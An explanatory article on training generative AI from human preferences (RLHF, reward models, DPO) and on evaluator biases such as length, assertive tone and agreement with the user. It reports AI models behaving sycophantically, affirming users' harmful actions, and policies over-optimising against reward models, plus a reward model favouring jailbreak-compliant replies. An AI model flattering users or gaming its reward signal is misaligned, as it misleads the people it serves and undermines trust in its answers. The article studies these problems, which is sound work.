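# Training generative AI on human preferences, and the biases of its evaluators

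## How preference training works and what counts as evaluator bias

Preference training adjusts a generative AI model that has already learned to imitate a large body of text, images or video. Developers have a judge evaluate the model's outputs, then change the model so that it produces more of what the judge scored highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although people now use that name loosely for several overlapping methods (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

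The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The *evaluator* is whatever judges those outputs. It may be a paid human rater, a second model fitted to raters' choices, a general language model prompted to act as a judge (an AI judge), a written list of criteria (a rubric) or a public vote. If an evaluator consistently favors long answers, or answers that agree with the user, the policy tends to produce more of them, because training raises the probability of outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

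### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary, a helpful answer or some physical movements. A backflip, for example, is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in terms of joint angles. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do one using human judgments. They showed people two clips of the robot's movements, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a model to those choices and used its output as the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores.

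*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. It matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the better summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated references.

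*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended preference training from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. To make the InstructGPT models, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on human-written demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons of outputs, and then trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

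### One prompt through the pipeline

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a public preference dataset. A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is better for a gift. One output lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose a rater picks the shorter one. The record of the prompt, the winning output and the losing output is called a *comparison*.

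A *reward model* turns such records into scores. It is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that puts out a single number, r, for a prompt and an output. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

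Here σ is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the reward model at first gives both necklace answers the same score, it predicts a 0.5 chance that the short one is preferred, and the loss is 0.693. Once training has put the short answer's score one point above the long one's, the predicted chance is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313. A single comparison changes the parameters only slightly. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and had raters rank between four and nine outputs for each, so one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. Adding the same constant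 to every output's score for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The same arithmetic shows what happens to a rater's taste. Let pairs of outputs differ in one feature only, say a bulleted list, and let raters choose the output with the list 60% of the time. Write d for the score difference that the list makes. The average loss is

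$$-0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln(1 - \sigma(d))$$

which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, that is, where d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. This is a *reward gap*, the difference in average score between outputs that have a feature and outputs that lack it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters will not shrink the gap. It will only pin down 0.405 more exactly.

In the last stage, the policy generates new answers to the necklace question and thousands of other prompts. The reward model scores each answer in place of a human rater, so no person has to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which in these early projects was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

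### What training against a score converges to

Left alone, this procedure would chase the highest score wherever it lay, including among odd outputs unlike anything a rater had ever judged. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy, the objective for a prompt x is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

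The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) under π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β weights the KL penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty too far, the predicted scores kept rising while raters liked the summaries less and less, which is called *over-optimisation*.

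The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

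The trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β). If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by one point, they end with odds of about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5. For the bulleted list, with its reward gap of 0.405, a policy that started out using lists half the time would use them 60% of the time at β = 1, all else equal. With any smaller β, it would use lists more often than raters chose them.

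The formula describes an ideal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that algorithms such as PPO approximate it when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the coefficient used above, so a large β there means strong optimisation.

Some developers use a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. In *best-of-N* sampling, they draw N outputs, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the policy's outputs, according to their rank. If U is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given one, selection multiplies that output's probability by N·U^(N−1), ignoring ties. With N = 4, an output at the top becomes four times as likely and one at the median becomes half as likely. A larger N favors high-scoring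 outputs more strongly, as a smaller β does in training.

### Dropping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be read backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the awkward part, since computing it would mean summing over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

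$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). On the necklace pair, it raises the probability of the short answer relative to the long one, each measured against the starting policy. It pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO does not score fresh outputs or use a reinforcement learning loop. The raters' comparisons now train the policy directly, so a taste that shows up in 60% of them is still part of the training signal.

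Both routes are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for language models, trains by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its developers preferred this to DPO because the reward then applies to the policy's own outputs rather than to a fixed dataset. Instead of gathering new human labels, they used an existing open reward model and took only the prompts from an older preference dataset, so any biases already in the reward model carried over into training. They also added a length penalty. In image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports on leading systems from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that the final training stage has settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of outputs for the same prompt against one another.

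### Bias, error and disagreement

*Evaluator bias* is a systematic difference between an evaluator's scores and a stated target. The *target* is what developers want the evaluator to measure, such as correctness or usefulness to the person who asked.

A reward gap alone therefore does not establish bias. If raters choose the longer of two summaries 60% of the time, and the longer one conveys the post better in those cases, the raters are judging accurately. Stiennon and colleagues found that their policy had learned to write longer summaries. After they controlled for length, raters' preference for its summaries over the reference summaries fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Whether those five points were bias depends on how much a summary's reader values coverage over brevity, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

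The target can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. A rater who rewarded a helpful answer to a dangerous request was following the training instructions but would have been biased by the standard of the final evaluations. The raters also had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what a user wanted.

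Since one evaluator often learns from another, each step needs its own check. Stiennon and colleagues recount that raters in an earlier summarisation project liked summaries that copied heavily from the source, but the researchers thought the results fairly poor, so the raters were biased when measured against the researchers' idea of quality. In the 2020 project, the reward model was biased when measured against its raters. People made small edits to improve summaries, and where an edit also made the summary shorter, a separate set of raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement.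 They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and biases related to the order of answers.

Unlike bias, random error has no direction, so it shrinks a gap in fitted reward towards zero but cannot create one. Christiano and colleagues built it into their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a 60% preference shows up as 59%, and the fitted gap falls from 0.405 to about 0.364.

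A good part of the noise in preference data seems to come from people disagreeing with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, so the overall figure could easily be ten points off, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale included.

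People also disagree with each other for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues looked at comparisons in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where raters preferred opposite outputs and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples and catalogued the causes, allowing more than one per case. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt that allowed several readings. In the necklace example, some raters wanted the 356-word answer and others the 53-word one, and neither preference is a mistake. Outright errors in the outputs were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

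Suppose raters all choose bulleted lists 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always choose lists and 40% never do. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives a reward gap of 0.405 in both cases, so the gap can't be used to distinguish a mild shared preference from a split among raters.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) offers a working test for bias in a reward model. It accepts a suspected cause only if the model's choice contradicts a clear human preference and counterfactual changes to the outputs, made in both directions, confirm that the suspected feature affects the score. The second condition matters because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a high score. The first condition treats human preferences as the standard, so the test will miss any bias that the reward model shares with the people who hold those preferences.

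### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that raters in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the same as the rate at which raters agreed with one another. Their accuracy was 69.6% for raters whose data was not used in training.

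Recent figures are similar. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of 1,350 response pairs about how AI agents handle private information, raters agreed on which response was better 78.1% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among its human annotators on 300 sampled pairs. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

Raw agreement overstates how consistent raters are when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is zero when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and one when they always agree. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response left out something it needed. But they marked only 16.5% of responses that way, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, so kappa for that label is only 0.120. Kappa for the choice of the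 better response is 0.606.

Filtering also changes agreement figures. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the raw judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The developers then kept the three most similar judgements for each task, and agreement in the final data rose above 0.791. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons. A high published kappa may therefore be a better measure of agreement in the filtered data than of agreement among the raters.

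Agreement between raters does not rule out bias, since raters who share a taste will agree more often. *TaP* found that language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. This could mean that the models judge more reliably or that they have the same preferences, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

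## Collecting comparisons: what human raters favour

A comparison records which output a rater chose, but very little about the conditions under which they chose it. The rater may have written the prompt or may be seeing it for the first time. They may have had ten minutes and a search engine, or less time and no way to look things up. The two outputs may differ by one sentence or come from different companies' models. Developers decide these conditions before rating begins, and their decisions affect which preferences the data records.

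*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets collected in quite different ways. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type their own prompts and vote between two replies, usually from different models. To study how values differ, the designers of Community Alignment had annotators in five countries choose among four replies. Raters' preference for agreeable replies is much weaker in Community Alignment than in the other two datasets, and the difference in collection methods is one likely reason.

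### What raters weigh

InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when labelling training data because the researchers had told them to. Without such instructions, raters set their own priorities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria the crowdworkers thought important, and had another group mark the same texts for ten kinds of error. They then estimated how far each error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

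Asking raters about one quality at a time is of limited help. Hosking and colleagues mixed in outputs that a model had written for other prompts. These outputs were off topic, but this did not change their factual accuracy, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects every later judgement. If so, scores for separate qualities may partly reflect the same overall impression.

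### Confident wording and unchecked facts

Hosking and colleagues then varied tone. They used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers annotated a subset to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive text and fewer in cautious text.

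The cautious outputs are the clearest sign that tone was driving the judgements. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68) and complexity (0.53), although people may see an answer as more assertive because it is good.

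The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis excludes refusals. The models date from 2023. The overconfidence bias that Fein and colleagues found in reward models in 2026 fits the same pattern, but it is only indirect evidence about people.

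In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) assembled 266 prompts, in each of which a user states a different misconception and asks for comment. For each prompt, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

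The agreeing replies in that experiment were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had sampled 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. But the raters were not the people who held the misconception, which ought to have made the truth easier to pick. Sharma and colleagues also mention limited time as a cause of rater error. Neither they nor Hosking's team varied the time allowed or compared raters with and without a search engine, so their experiments don't show how much more time or a search engine would help.

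### Which outputs raters get to compare

Raters can reward a good correction only if one of the replies they are comparing contains it. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 to score replies to a set of misconceptions. When the correction only stated that the claim was wrong, the model gave a higher score to the reply that agreed with the user 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

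The judge here was a reward model trained partly on human choices. People may be less extreme, but the lesson still applies to data collection. If most corrections in a dataset are curt, raters who dislike curtness will produce data in which agreement looks better than correction. Length can distort the data in the same way when the agreeing replies are also longer.

Shapira and colleagues show that only a *mixed pair*, in which one reply endorses the user's mistaken view and the other corrects it, can shift the score of agreement relative to correction. The shift depends on the average log-odds across the mixed pairs, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that raters choose the agreeing reply. So raters can choose agreement most of the time without creating a reward gap in its favor.

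In a hypothetical example, raters compare each of ten agreeing replies with the same correction. They choose each of nine replies over the correction 60% of the time, which puts each 0.405 points above it. The tenth is so badly wrong that they choose it only 2% of the time, which puts it 3.89 points below. Across all ten pairs, raters choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the agreeing replies average 0.02 points less than the correction. If the developers had left out the tenth reply, the agreeing replies would have averaged 0.405 points more than the correction.

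The average can also mislead in the other direction. A policy that starts out equally likely to agree or correct, and is trained against these ten scores at β = 1, would end up agreeing about 57% of the time. It would nearly stop producing the tenth reply and produce more of the other nine. Adding a few outrageous examples of flattery to a dataset may therefore improve the average without reducing ordinary flattery much.

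### How much agreement earns

The first careful estimate of what raters reward came from 15,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

where φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are level. Each αᵢ works like a reward gap with the other features held fixed. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

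No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to an α of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. How well the regression separates the effect of truthfulness from that of matching the user depends on GPT-4's ability to tell a true reply from an agreeable one. The replies also came from models now several generations old.

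Later work has mostly found small effects in the same direction. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined softer forms of flattery in 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets. Preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective 38% of the time, compared with 33% for rejected replies, and avoided clear guidance 58% of the time, compared with 54%. Whether a reply accepted the user's framing of the problem made no significant difference. An AI model, rather than people, rated the replies in one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, so the researchers' sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF is a cleaner test of human preferences. In that sample, preferred replies validated the user 5% of the time, compared with 4% for rejected replies, and were indirect 47% of the time, compared with 41%.

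None of this establishes bias yet, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

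| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
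| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. If the replies had differed only in agreeableness, these rates would correspond to reward gaps of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10, respectively. The replies also differed in other ways, so these gaps are rough conversions of the win rates, not estimates of the effect of agreeableness alone.

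The breakdown by type of claim is more informative than the totals. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreeable replies comes from cases where the user had a point. Voters on Chatbot Arena preferred agreement most strongly when users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, which is where it does the most harm. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers report any category with more than 100 cases, and chance alone could move the margin in a category that small by ten points or more. A 20-point difference between datasets is harder to dismiss as noise, but a margin of −2.3 may well be zero.

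Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. That seems right about the raters, but it doesn't settle what a model learns from them. If raters prefer agreement whenever users are correct, a reward model may learn to favour agreement whether or not the user is correct, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. In that case, the raters' good judgments would still have produced training data that rewards flattery.

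### When the rater is also the user

Paid raters usually judge answers to problems that are not their own. A chatbot's users have a stake in the answer, but when they press thumbs-up they have normally seen only one reply, so they may miss faults that a comparison would reveal.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the largest experiments on how people respond in that position, published in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or deceptive actions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

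That figure is easy to misread as a ratio. The researchers selected Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be at fault, so the human affirmation rate was zero by construction, and the models' 51% must be a difference in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives 48% for the general advice and 47% for the harmful actions. The three numbers average about 49, so the headline figure is probably in percentage points too.

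The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In some, people read about a hypothetical dispute and a reply that either affirmed the person asking or did not. In the live version, described in an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be affirming or not. The affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

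People who got the affirming replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again, The Decoder reports. They also trusted it more and often described it as objective or fair. But they were more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chat, and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other party in the conflict, 75% of participants whose chatbot had not affirmed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had.

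If the target is advice that serves the user well, these ratings are biased. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments measure ratings, not choices between two answers. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and the human baseline relies on Reddit users' judgments of who is at fault. Nobody trained a model on the results. The researchers argue that developers who optimise for short-term satisfaction could reinforce flattery, and OpenAI attributed the problems with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

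### Why raters reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favour replies that agree with the user. A rater may prefer a reply that feels supportive or saves the user's face, whether or not the rater shares the user's belief. A rater may also hold the same mistaken belief as the user and so think the agreeing reply is correct. This second mechanism, which they call self-agreement, can operate even if the rater has no preference for flattery.

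The remedy depends on the explanation. Using better-informed raters, or giving raters time to check, should reduce self-agreement. It would do little about a rater who knows that the user is wrong and prefers the kinder answer anyway. The instructions matter more for that rater.

Existing experiments contain hints of both. In the misconception test, raters made the most mistakes on the hardest claims, as one would expect if they were fooled or shared the error. That explanation is less plausible for the experiments on personal disputes. In the 2025 preprint, people rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% higher, both in the live chat and when they read about a hypothetical person's dispute. People evidently don't need a personal stake to like affirmation. However, those readers had to put themselves in the hypothetical person's place, so they weren't neutral judges.

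If self-agreement is an important cause, who writes the prompts should matter. People who rate replies to their own questions bring their own misconceptions to the rating, which a separate rater may not share. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not test, that *author-coupled* labelling, where the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling.

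The Chatbot Arena figures are mixed evidence. Voters there write their own prompts and strongly preferred agreement on invalid moral claims, but on contested factual claims the margin was smaller in Chatbot Arena (7.8 points) than in HH-RLHF (9.8). The two datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and replies. A proper test would keep the prompts and replies fixed, and have the prompt's author judge some pairs and a stranger judge others. It would also have to rule out the alternative explanation that authors simply enjoy support more than strangers do.

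### The conditions of the work

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the state raters are in could affect their preferences, as well as what they know and like. Some annotation workers spend long shifts on violent or abusive material, with low pay and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain may lead people to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could carry over from safety labelling to preference ranking, or come from distressing prompts in the ranking work itself.

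Strain on raters could bias preference data towards comforting replies. For example, if raters made 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raised the chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference for that reply would rise by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. Raters who would otherwise split evenly between two replies would then choose the comforting one 53% of the time, and the fitted reward difference would be ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 in its favour.

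Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove that shift. It may not even add much precision, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and upsetting prompts may make similar errors. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their data would be about as precise as data from 48 independent raters. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters.

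The paper presents an audit framework and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of any effect on preference labels. Its evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater will increasingly favour unconditional validation as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of who rated what and when, which AI companies and their contractors hold. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

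## Pooling raters who disagree

When raters compare only two outputs, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives the higher score to the one that most of them prefer. With three outputs, it may not. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The model can then score B above A, even though most raters prefer A, because B wins every comparison with C and A wins only 60% of them.

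| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives, known in voting theory as the *Borda count*. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score. Under this ranking, output A can beat every rival by 60 to 40 and still score lower than output B, if B beats the other outputs by wide enough margins.

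The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, a small change to any one score no longer helps, and setting the derivative to zero gives, for every output y,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each output's total win rate, but not necessarily the result of each pair. In the example, solving the three equations gives scores of 0 for C, 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. With those scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do. More data would not correct this, because no set of three scores fits all three results.

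A policy that starts out equally likely to produce each output would end up producing B 51% of the time at β = 1 and 77% at β = 0.25. As β decreases, the output that most raters rank first gradually disappears.

B may still be the better answer, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones. Its critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

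The role of C, which no rater ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A would win, but B overtakes A once C makes up more than a third of the answers that raters compare with B. Language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the ranking can depend on how often a weak answer happens to appear in the sample.

The winner changes again when developers collapse several raters' labels into a majority vote before fitting, as many do. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories. A has two victories and B has one, so A now gets the highest score.

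The Borda count at least keeps B above C, since every rater prefers B. Even that can fail if the reward must be a linear function of an output's features, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), and this can happen with any convex loss, including Bradley-Terry. The last layer of a reward model is usually linear, but training also adjusts the features that go into it, so it's unclear how often the failure matters in practice.

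### Hidden context and missing stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs in which one reply was safe and the other complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful content. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%.

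Their main illustration is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and that information about the grant is worth 10 points to each of them and −0.5 points to everyone else. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 points. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, which gives it a score 1.39 below the alternative. If it were worth one point to low-income users, the average would be −0.2, but the comparisons would have the same results.

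Comparisons record which output someone preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. But if the variation due to hidden context has the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions preference learning does rank outputs by average utility. Grant information breaks that assumption because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about the wording of a greeting.

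Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five raters about stakes directly, by having them say how much they would pay to replace one reply with another in more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical. Raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone, which is somewhat unsurprising, since it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The researchers were trying to recover a single developer's preferences, so they divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This makes the raters comparable by removing any overall difference in how much they care, but that difference is part of what a developer pooling different people would want to know.

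### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the damage. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each output, and assume that a user chooses x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). A larger b means choices follow utilities more reliably. (The paper writes β for b, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

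If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

no matter how many users take part. At b = 5, a user who values one output at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. D is then about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is roughly 39% of the achievable average utility. Without a KL constraint, the proven guarantee for the Borda count is D², or about 16%, although its true worst case may be better than that.

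The proof describes a small minority who value one output at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else slightly prefers any other output to that one. With the right group sizes, raters split 50 to 50 on every pair of outputs. The minority's output has D times the average utility of the others, but the data don't show which output it is.

Keeping the policy near its starting point can make the distortion of RLHF and DPO much worse. In one constructed case, nearly all comparisons involve an output that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the other two outputs in the wrong order, which are the ones the policy has to choose between. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with b.

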